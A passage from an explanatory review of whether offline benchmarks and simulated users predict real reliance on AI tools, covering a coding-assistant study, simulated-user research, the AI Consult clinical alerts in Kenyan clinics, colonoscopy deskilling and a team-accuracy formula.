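Programmers without a model took 400 seconds per task, and only the time saving with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. Models with higher benchmark scores mostly saved more time, except for GPT-4o, whose group the researchers added later and did not randomise with the others. But the time savings were not proportional to the benchmark scores. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than the 7b version on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and its users were 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

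How often programmers accepted a model's suggestions was not a good guide to its usefulness either. They accepted 15% of the suggestions GPT-3.5 made as they typed and only 5% of CodeLlama-34b's, though the two models saved similar amounts of time overall. Programmers complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions often ignored the code they had already written. Mozannar and colleagues also point out that people sometimes accept a suggestion just to see it formatted, then delete it. A company that judged its coding assistant by acceptance rate could therefore replace a model that was saving its programmers time.

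### Simulated users that learn from real ones

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so developers still want a simulated user that behaves like a real one. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user, first with instructions alone and then after training on real conversations about 60% of their questions. They tested both versions on the remaining questions by comparing each version's accuracy with that of real people.

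| Method of predicting people's accuracy | Correlation for GPT-4o users | Correlation for Llama users |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user with instructions only | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulated user predicted people's results less accurately than the model's solo score, meaning its score when tested without a user. It made too few of the mistakes people make and greatly overestimated how well they would do. Training improved its predictions a lot, but for Llama they were still only slightly better than the solo score. The trained version had also learned from people using the same two models on the same kinds of question, so a developer with a new product would probably need to collect new conversations first.

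Tests with simulated users can also predict an AI agent's average success rate roughly correctly but be wrong about individual tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that handles retail requests such as returns. The study used 18 tasks on which the agent's success rate with simulated users ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, for an average of 50%. With real American users, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. But its success rate with them was 30.8% on the tasks it had always failed with simulated users, and only 39.0% on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

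Some of this is regression to the mean, because the researchers ran each task only five times with simulated users. A task that the agent can complete 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row. The simulation's average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that chance is less likely to explain. The agent also succeeded less often for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

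Results also depend on which model plays the user. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Developers of new tests still often rely on one model. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 5 for all its simulated users, although its developers compared six candidates before choosing it.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports more encouraging results from simulated users who received profiles of real people, including their background and writing style. The simulated users' ratings of AI assistants on mathematics tutoring and document writing had a rank correlation of 0.7 with real people's ratings. Such ratings could help a developer find out which assistant people will like. They are weaker evidence about reliance, since programmers' preferences in the coding study did not match how much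 time they saved.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested simulated reliance directly. They used an earlier experiment in which 50 people saw the opening words of an AI's answer, which sounded confident, moderately confident or unsure, and chose whether to rely on the full answer or look the question up themselves. The table gives the share of decisions to rely on the AI, averaged over five subject areas.

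| Opening words | People | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 87% | 10% | 20% | 93% |
| Moderately confident | 54% | 13% | 14% | 93% |
| Unsure | 9% | 0% | 1% | 77% |

People responded strongly to how confident the AI sounded, but two of the three simulated users looked nearly everything up, and the third relied on the AI most of the time even when it sounded unsure. Larger models did better in a separate test, but the best one still missed the human reliance rates by an average of 22.5 points. Always guessing the overall human average would have missed by 27.2 points.

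One larger model, Qwen 72B, ranked the conditions in nearly the same order as people, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Most of that order comes from people relying more on confident answers than hesitant ones, which a developer could guess without a simulation. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the most capable current models might match people more closely. They also compared the models with only one experiment, which had 50 people, and had only its published averages.

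## A decision-support tool in Kenyan primary care

AI Consult uses a language model to check clinicians' notes while they see patients at Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. It reads whatever the clinician has already entered in the medical record, whereas a person asking a chatbot about symptoms has to decide which details to type. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients on their own after three years of study and a supervised year of practice. Reviewers rated most of the tool's advice highly from the start, but clinicians' reliance on it varied a lot as Penda changed when the advice appeared and how managers responded when clinicians ignored it.

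### Version 1: advice at the press of a button

Penda launched the first version of the tool in February 2024. Clinicians who wanted advice clicked a button in the patient's electronic record, chose what they wanted feedback on and read the model's answer. Penda's quality team then audited 100 random cases, scoring each answer from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64 answers scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3. The last case had too little documentation to assess. The team judged none of the answers unsafe.

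Despite these scores, clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and the auditors found many cases in which clinicians had ignored correct and practical advice. The 60% figure probably comes from late in the rollout. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, checked the system's logs from February to September 2024 and found that clinicians had opened the tool in 21.7% of 258,106 visits, with use rising from 4% to 47% over the eight months.

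Clinicians rated 31% of the tool's answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up. But clinicians could rate an answer only if they had opened the tool, so the ratings don't show why they left it closed in more than three quarters of visits.

Interviews showed that clinicians opened the tool for difficult or unclear cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar. This saves time, but the tool can't correct a mistake the clinician doesn't suspect. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that overconfidence will lead clinicians to underuse a tool that responds only when asked. Long answers also discouraged clinicians from using the tool. Requests for the fullest kind of answer fell from 22% of uses in June to 9% in September, while most clinicians came to prefer a summary of a paragraph or less.

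### A larger review found some harmful advice

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. The physicians found that 99% of the tool's answers agreed with local guidelines, but that 115 (7.8%) contained a recommendation they considered harmful.

At that rate, only about 1 in 3,000 audits of 99 answers would find no harmful advice, so the two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards. Penda's auditors gave each answer a single score, and a mostly excellent answer with one bad suggestion could still have earned a 4. If only the 2.5% of answers with major safety concerns counted, about 8% of such audits would find none.

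Clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of consultations. Even so, 67 of the harmful recommendations (58%) ended up at least partly in the final record. The tool corrected clinicians' own mistakes less often. The reviewers saw a risk in the clinician's first notes in 666 cases, and the advice led the clinician to remove or reduce it in 118 of them (18%).

The two percentages are not strictly comparable. The most common harmful recommendation was an inappropriate medicine, which the clinician may sometimes have planned to prescribe anyway. Follow-up found that none of the harmful advice had injured a patient. Still, the review contains no evidence that clinicians were mainly ignoring the bad advice and following the good.

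### Moving the advice to the right moment

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with automatic checks. OpenAI's GPT-4o now reads the record in the background each time the clinician finishes one of five parts: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. If it finds no problem, a green tick appears. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. A serious concern produces a red pop-up, which she must read and acknowledge before continuing, but she can reject the advice.

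Penda first tried running the checks only when a clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Running the checks too early doesn't work either, because the model flags information as missing when the clinician was about to write it. Penda settled on running them when the clinician moves on from a part of the record.

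Deciding what deserved a red alert was also difficult. Penda set the threshold by describing each colour, with examples, in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs counted as red because a clinician can hardly choose tests without them. At first, the model also raised red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have forced clinicians to drastically change how they took notes, so Penda changed the threshold to produce fewer of them and avoid alert fatigue. An expert scoring the original alerts one at a time could have marked nearly all of them correct.

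Testing before the launch caught some problems. When a clinician acknowledged a red alert, the software counted the part she was working on as finished and ran another check, which could set off a series of pop-ups. An early design also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming.

Other problems appeared only in live use. When many clinicians used the tool at once, the model took much longer to respond, and staff observing them noticed that feedback was arriving too late. Engineers rewrote the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Penda had already chosen a fast model over slower ones that reason at length, because even good advice is hard to act on when it arrives late.

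Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had left the room, so a warning about a prescription could appear when the patient was already collecting the medicine. Penda had to persuade these clinicians to write during the visit, which was a major change for some of them. An offline test that grades the model's answer to a completed record would not reveal the delay or this habit.

### Measuring reliance with hidden alerts

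From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran the tool in the background and logged the alerts without showing them to the clinicians.

Penda tracked reliance with its "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check on at least one part of the record was red. Suppose a clinician prescribes an antibiotic for a cold and gets a red alert. If she removes the antibiotic, the model checks again and will probably return yellow or green, so the visit won't count as left in red. It will count if she acknowledges the alert and carries on. A high rate could mean that clinicians don't see the alerts, don't read them or disagree with them.

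The hidden alerts are needed as a comparison group to interpret this rate. A clinician who adds missing vital signs a minute after a red alert may have been going to do so anyway, and without the comparison that change would be attributed to the tool. The table gives approximate rates from the study's weekly data.

| | With alerts, at the start | With alerts, at the end | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
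| First check was red | 45% | 35% | 45–50% throughout |
| Visit left in red | 35–40% | 20% | 35–40% at the start, 40% at the end |

In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than those who couldn't. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, found them generally good and concluded that the problem was how clinicians responded to them.

In March, they began a campaign to change it. Respected colleagues at each clinic, called peer champions, showed others how they used the tool and coached them weekly. Training sessions presented real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved a patient's care. Managers also told each clinician their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their colleagues', and many were surprised by their ranking.

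By the end, the share of visits left in red among clinicians who saw alerts had fallen to half that of the comparison group, whose alerts were hidden. This was partly because clinicians who saw alerts made fewer mistakes in the first place, as the share of their visits whose first check was red fell too. They also resolved a larger share of the alerts they got. Assuming every visit left in red had started red, they were resolving 15 of every 35 visits that started red (43%) by the end, compared with 11–20% in the comparison group.

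The improvement did not last for all clinicians. The tenth with the lowest rates of visits left in red went from up to 20% to none. Those with the highest rates improved at first but then slipped back, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had generally disengaged from the tool.

Coaching probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the study can't isolate its effect. The engineers sped up the tool and refined the model's instructions during the first month, and clinicians had more practice by March. Penda coached everyone who had the alerts, so no group had the faster tool without coaching.

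### Fewer errors in the records

The study reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579. To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows, with 95% confidence intervals, how much less common errors were among clinicians with alerts.

| Type of error | First month | After the campaign began |
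|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% fewer (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% fewer (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% fewer (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% fewer (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer (5.6 more to 17.1 fewer) | 16.0% fewer (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer (3.0 more to 11.1 fewer) | 12.7% fewer (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. The paper's figures imply that in the later period, the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 50%, and the share with a diagnostic error from about 35% to 29%. The larger benefit after the first month is consistent with the fall in the left-in-red rate. But a rough calculation from the intervals shows that the improvement between periods in either type of error, taken alone, could be due to chance.

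The physicians judged care only from the records, and clinicians with alerts wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end). A fuller note can make the same care look better, especially for history-taking. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. This disagreement adds noise, which would more likely hide a real effect than create a false one.

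OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and employed several of the researchers. It also selected the physicians who rated the records. Those physicians knew nothing about the tool or the purpose of the study, so they had no obvious way to favour the tool, but choices made in the analysis could still have favoured it.

Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the records. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. One explanation they offer is that clinicians had been revising their notes to get better feedback from a language model, which raised the ratings the notes received from other language models. A developer who relied on automated grading would have overestimated the benefit.

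The same concern applies to the left-in-red rate, because the same model raises the alert and determines whether the clinician has resolved it. The physicians' ratings support the measure for some kinds of alert. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits whose treatment was left in red, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green. For the choice of tests, however, they found errors in 29% of visits left in red and 31% of those left in green, so ignoring a red alert about tests was not a sign of worse care, at least in the small number of such visits in the sample.

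The tool lengthened the median consultation from 13.0 minutes without alerts to 16.4 with them. In follow-up calls about a week later, 3.8% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the group without alerts said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the call.

During the first month, according to Penda's safety reports, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool had issued several red alerts. The alerts recommended oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Red alerts were not yet reliably visible on clinicians' screens, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. An offline test would count these alerts as correct even if the clinician never saw them.

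### A randomised trial with patients' outcomes

A randomised trial of almost the same tool began on April 22, 2025, four days after the rollout ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing or analysing the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

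The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return with the same symptoms, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it.

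The likely reason is that the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with a larger share of its patients there will have more failures for reasons unrelated to the tool.

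An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. In the table, the tool prevents a quarter of failures at both clinics.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where failures are common | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic where failures are rare | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The combined figures make the tool look harmful because most patients in the tool group attended the clinic with more failures. The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it compares patients at the same clinic, but it comes from a statistical model fitted to only 196 failures. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could mislead readers into thinking that fewer failures occurred in the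 group with the tool.

The result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit or with none. The researchers' estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only advises. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Alastair Denniston, another researcher, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that get better without treatment. For those patients, even a clearly better decision may not change the outcome.

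The clinicians' records did improve. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But the researchers found no clear improvement in specific decisions. For example, clinicians used antibiotics correctly for 42% of patients with a fever with the tool and 46% without it. These groups were small, so the researchers could have missed a moderate improvement.

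The earlier rollout may have made the tool's effect look smaller than it was. The trial took place in the same clinics only days later, so some clinicians in the control group had probably worked with the alerts for weeks. If they kept the habits they had learned, their patients would have benefited too.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 91.8% of them to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel concluded that 71.6% of these decisions were not clinically justified.

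That figure could suggest that clinicians were following bad advice, but the breakdown shows the opposite.

| | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel's view of the advice** | | | | |
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| **Panel's view of the clinician's decision** | | | | |
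| Justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |
| Not justified | 15 | 487 | 214 | 716 |

Of the 716 decisions that the panel considered unjustified, 701 followed the advice only partly or not at all, so the panel was mostly objecting to under-reliance. It approved of 180 of the 195 decisions to follow an alert fully. The number of fully followed alerts with good advice was also 180, so the panel may have approved whenever a clinician did everything that good advice recommended.

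An alert responds to something the clinician has already written, so these data resemble the laboratory studies in which people answer first. If all 918 good alerts caught real mistakes, then *r*, the chance that a clinician who is wrong switches to correct advice, was between 0.20 and 0.78. The lower figure includes only alerts that clinicians followed fully, and the higher one adds those they followed partly. The range is wide because an alert can recommend several things at once. For example, an alert might recommend taking a missing temperature and stopping an unnecessary antibiotic, and a clinician who does only one of these has partly followed it.

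Clinicians showed some ability to recognise bad advice. They rejected 40% of the unsafe or inappropriate alerts outright, compared with 22% of the good ones. But they fully followed about a fifth of the alerts in each group. Only 42 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, so the rates for that group are imprecise.

Some of the decisions the panel called unjustified may have been reasonable. The panel worked from the records, while the clinician had the patient in the room and knew which medicines the clinic had in stock. In the 2025 survey, one clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. But the panel's physicians had all practised in Kenya for at least ten years and would have known about many such constraints, so local knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the 701 cases.

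Limited time and familiar advice may explain more of them. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour. She says a yellow alert about a baby's fast heart rate led her to find a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. But she finds the tool's recommendations helpful only about half the time, although they are seldom wrong. The panel's 91.8% doesn't distinguish correct advice that helps the clinician from correct advice that doesn't, and neither did the reviewers' score for SHAKED.

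Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to follow the alerts, because they wanted to test the tool under ordinary conditions. The adherence they measured is therefore a better guide for a clinic that plans only to install the software than for one willing to repeat Penda's coaching and individual feedback.

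## How the cases compare: what changed reliance and which tests came closest

The table shows how each tool performed without users and what people did once they had it. The second column includes some figures from live use, such as experts' ratings of a tool's output, because these, like benchmark scores, don't measure how people respond to the advice. The table omits the cockpit experiments and the Allegheny hotline study because neither compared an offline score with later use.

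| Case | Result without users | What people did | Did the first predict the second? | Design of the study with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model in the laboratory | Missed by 22 percentiles, against 27 for people | Those who had watched it perform were less likely to bet on it | No | Randomised, small stakes |
| Older mammography software (CAD) | Marked 77% of missed cancers | Radiologists found almost the same number of cancers | No | Large, not randomised |
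| Newer screening AI in Germany | Simulation raised sensitivity by 2.6 points | Radiologists accepted 48% of alerts and found 17.6% more cancers | Direction yes, size no | Large, not randomised |
| Risk scores in courts | Simulation cut crime by up to 24.7% | Virginia judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for alternative sentences | No | Policy change, with a different tool from the simulation |
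| First Epic sepsis model | AUC of 0.76–0.83 from its developer, 0.63 at Michigan | Staff at one health system acknowledged 13% of alerts | Developer's figure no, Michigan's perhaps | One system's count |
| TREWS sepsis alerts | Flagged 82% of patients with sepsis | Clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts | Perhaps | Five hospitals, no control group |
| Chest X-ray AI | Beat 78% of the radiologists | Radiologists moved towards its predictions but became no more accurate | No | Experiment on past cases |
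| Skin-lesion AI | 79% accurate | Dermatologists' accuracy rose one point, to 65% | No | Experiment with images |
| GPT-4 for diagnosis | Scored 92%, against 74% for physicians | Physicians using it scored 76% | No | Randomised, written cases |
| SHAKED in an emergency department | Reviewers approved 99 of 100 outputs | Use fell from 68% to 30% | No | One hospital, four weeks |
| Chatbots for the public | Named a relevant condition in 95% of scenarios | Fewer than 34.5% of users' answers named one | No | Randomised, written scenarios |
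| AI Consult in Kenya | Reviewers judged 91.8% of red alerts safe and appropriate | Clinicians followed 19.5% fully and 57.3% partly | No | Review of alerts within a randomised trial |

The table can't show how often offline tests fail in general. Researchers have probably written up the failures more often, because a tool that people use just as its developer expected makes a less interesting paper. The rows also use different measures, and the two marked "perhaps" involve products that differed in much more than accuracy.

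Most of the offline results overstated how much the tools would help people, though few tools clearly did harm. Chatbot users named fewer conditions than people who searched for themselves, and CAD at first led to more recalls without finding more cancers. In most other cases, people did about as well with the tool as without it, or somewhat better.

The tests that came closest either measured people's responses or left fewer decisions to people. Reader studies of how radiologists reacted to CAD's marks came closer than counts of the marks. In the German simulation, the AI decided the cases it was confident about. Among the chatbot tests, simulated users trained on real conversations best predicted people's accuracy.

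*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of the gap in the public chatbot study a better offline test could have found. The models scored 95% on the doctors' full scenarios, 83% on single messages written by users and 64% over whole conversations, while users' own answers scored 34%. About half of the 61-point gap arose before users decided anything, and the rest appeared only when they made decisions. A developer could find the first half by replaying real users' messages to the model, but would have to collect those messages first, because simulated patients described their symptoms too well. The split comes from one study and may differ for other tools.

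Asking users for their opinion is a poor substitute for observing their decisions. Raman and colleagues describe a study by Abaluck and colleagues (2026) in which health workers preferred the notes they had written with a language model's help, but the model did not make them better at choosing which patients to test.

### What changed reliance

The next table groups the factors by what they affect. "Field" means researchers observed people doing their ordinary work, and "simulation" covers laboratory experiments and invented or past cases.

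| Factor | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Adoption** | | |
| Effort | Kenyan clinicians opened a tool behind a button in 21.7% of visits, and German radiologists left a viewer that displayed images awkwardly | Field |
| Delay | Feedback in Kenya arrived too late to be useful until engineers sped it up | Field, staff observation only |
| Workload | Doctors opened SHAKED less often with each hour on shift | Field, cause unclear |
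| **Adherence to correct advice** | | |
| Alert burden | Radiologists dismissed nearly all of CAD's marks, and clinicians answered sepsis alerts less promptly after a day with many | Field, no experiment |
| Trust | People turned away from a forecasting model after seeing its errors | Simulation only |
| Incentives | Kenyan clinicians resolved more alerts after coaching and personal feedback | Field, coaching not isolated |
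| **Resistance to wrong advice** | | |
| Expertise | Wrong advice misled clinicians with less training in the task more often | Simulation only |
| Time to check | People with other tasks missed more of an automated system's failures | Simulation only |
| Explanations | Mostly failed to help people spot bad advice | Simulation only |
| Separate information | Allegheny workers overrode faulty scores when they could see the family's real history | Field |

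Researchers have mostly studied adoption in the field and resistance in simulations, for practical reasons. An experimenter who hands participants a tool can't learn whether they would have opened it themselves. At work, nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong, so measuring resistance requires long follow-up, expert review or an accident like Allegheny's software fault. As a result, less is known about *s* in real use than about any other part of the team-accuracy formula.

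Interviews suggest other reasons for not using a tool. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, who talked about their own experience, the model's flaws, the consequences for themselves and the effects on others. A lawyer objected that a defence attorney can cross-examine an expert witness but not a risk score. Several interviewees preferred chatbots to tools that give a single recommendation, because they could ask a chatbot questions. Everyone interviewed used AI at least occasionally, so the study may have missed the objections of people who refuse to use it.

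The evidence on time to check is stronger than you would expect from its "simulation only" label, because it comes from different kinds of work. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, also links automation bias to time pressure and heavy workload. It notes that hospitals often buy AI to relieve busy staff, who are least able to check it.

Some measures that increase adherence could also weaken resistance. If a manager praises clinicians for clearing red alerts, the easiest way to earn praise is to accept every alert, including the wrong ones. Coaching based on cases where the alert was right has the same weakness. The coaching could include cases where a colleague rightly rejected an alert, but none of the studies tested this.

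### Whether the person or the AI is better alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and people using the AI. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so that studies with different scoring can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

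People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54), as in the chest X-ray, skin-lesion and GPT-4 diagnosis studies.

One experiment in the analysis used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI. They classified bird pictures with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. If each question had two possible answers and errors were independent, people settled about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly for the reviews and 86% for the birds. Always following the AI would have settled 69% of the review disagreements correctly. Vaccaro and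 colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

In these studies, AI help improved people's performance more when the AI outperformed them (*g* = 0.74 compared with people alone), so a developer who measures the AI's and people's performance offline can roughly guess the benefit. The guess is rough because about 94% of the variation in how much AI helped people reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. For example, the physicians with GPT-4 and the radiologists with the chest X-ray AI gained little or nothing from an AI that outperformed them.

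The analysis also found that showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, which agrees with the clinical experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain over the better of the two working alone (*g* = 0.22) could be due to chance. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about systems like those in the Swedish and German screening studies, where the AI sorted the cases first. Most of its experiments also predate the wide use of chatbots.

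### Reliance and skill after months of use

Reliance can rise or fall after a launch. Judges in Kentucky gradually returned to their old habits, while radiologists came to accept more of the positive results from an AI that detects blood clots. People's own skill may also change, and the most direct evidence of this comes from colonoscopy.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 19 experienced doctors did without such software before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. The centres switched it on only on certain days. In roughly the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer,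 in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to depend on the software and paid less attention without it. But the study was observational, and the doctors' workload also changed. The centres performed 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The patients also differed between the periods, although adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged.

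The examinations with AI also suggest that something besides skill changed. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the software arrived, although this difference could be due to chance. If lost skill were the whole explanation, the software would have made up for only about half of the loss. Yet Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such software raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

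Later studies did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
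| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Once the researchers accounted for differences between doctors, neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from its results at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterwards, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That interval includes some loss of skill, but not the 31% fall in the odds that Budzyń and colleagues estimated. The studies used different software and counted different growths, so they don't directly contradict each other. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI while they had it, so even a result from randomised trials may not apply to every group of users.

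*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors, which was also not randomised. In examinations without AI, doctors who had already detected many adenomas kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. Some loss of skill remains possible, but most of the evidence for it still comes from the Polish study.

A hospital could easily overlook such a loss. In the first worked example of team accuracy, a person who was right 80% of the time alone reached 92.8% with the AI. If her own accuracy drops to 70% and nothing else changes, team accuracy falls only to 90.2%, and the full ten-point loss appears when the software is unavailable.

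### What each proposed test can reveal about *r* and *s*

A rearrangement of the team-accuracy formula shows what each test measures. Let *A* be the share of cases where the AI is right and the person alone is wrong, and *B* the share where the AI is wrong and the person alone is right. The change in accuracy from using the AI is

Gain = *A* × *r* − *B* × (1 − *s*)

Shadow mode can measure *A* and *B* on live cases if someone later establishes the right answers, but it can't measure *r* or *s*. Suppose a silent run of 1,000 cases finds 80 where only the AI was right and 40 where only the clinician was. With *r* and *s* both at 0.8, the tool would add 56 correct decisions. With the dermatologists' values of 0.10 and 0.86, it would add about two. The hospital can therefore learn from shadow mode that the tool could add at most 80 correct decisions, but not how many it would add in use.

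In an early live evaluation, a small number of clinicians use the tool on real patients. Vasey and colleagues wrote the DECIDE-AI guideline for reporting such studies, with input from 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups, according to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. The guideline covers clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Its checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, includes describing the intended users and how the tool will fit into patients' care. These are the right things to examine to find problems with adoption, such as the late alerts in Kenya or the falling use of SHAKED.

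But DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting, and a study can follow it without measuring *r* or *s*. A small study would struggle to measure *s* anyway. If an AI is wrong on 5% of 200 cases, clinicians have at most ten chances to resist it. If they resist seven of ten, the estimate of *s* is 0.7, with an interval from about 0.35 to 0.93. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains that CONSORT-AI, a related guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends analysing cases where errors occurred. That analysis could help estimate *s* if researchers also recorded what clinicians did with the wrong advice.

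Randomised access means giving the tool to some clinicians or for some cases at random. On its own, it measures the overall gain, which already includes the cases where people never opened the tool. It can't separate *r* from *s*. Researchers can separate them, however, by running the AI silently in the comparison group, as Penda did during its rollout in Kenya, and then establishing which advice was right. Under the formula's assumptions,

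*r* = (accuracy with tool − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without), on cases where the AI is right

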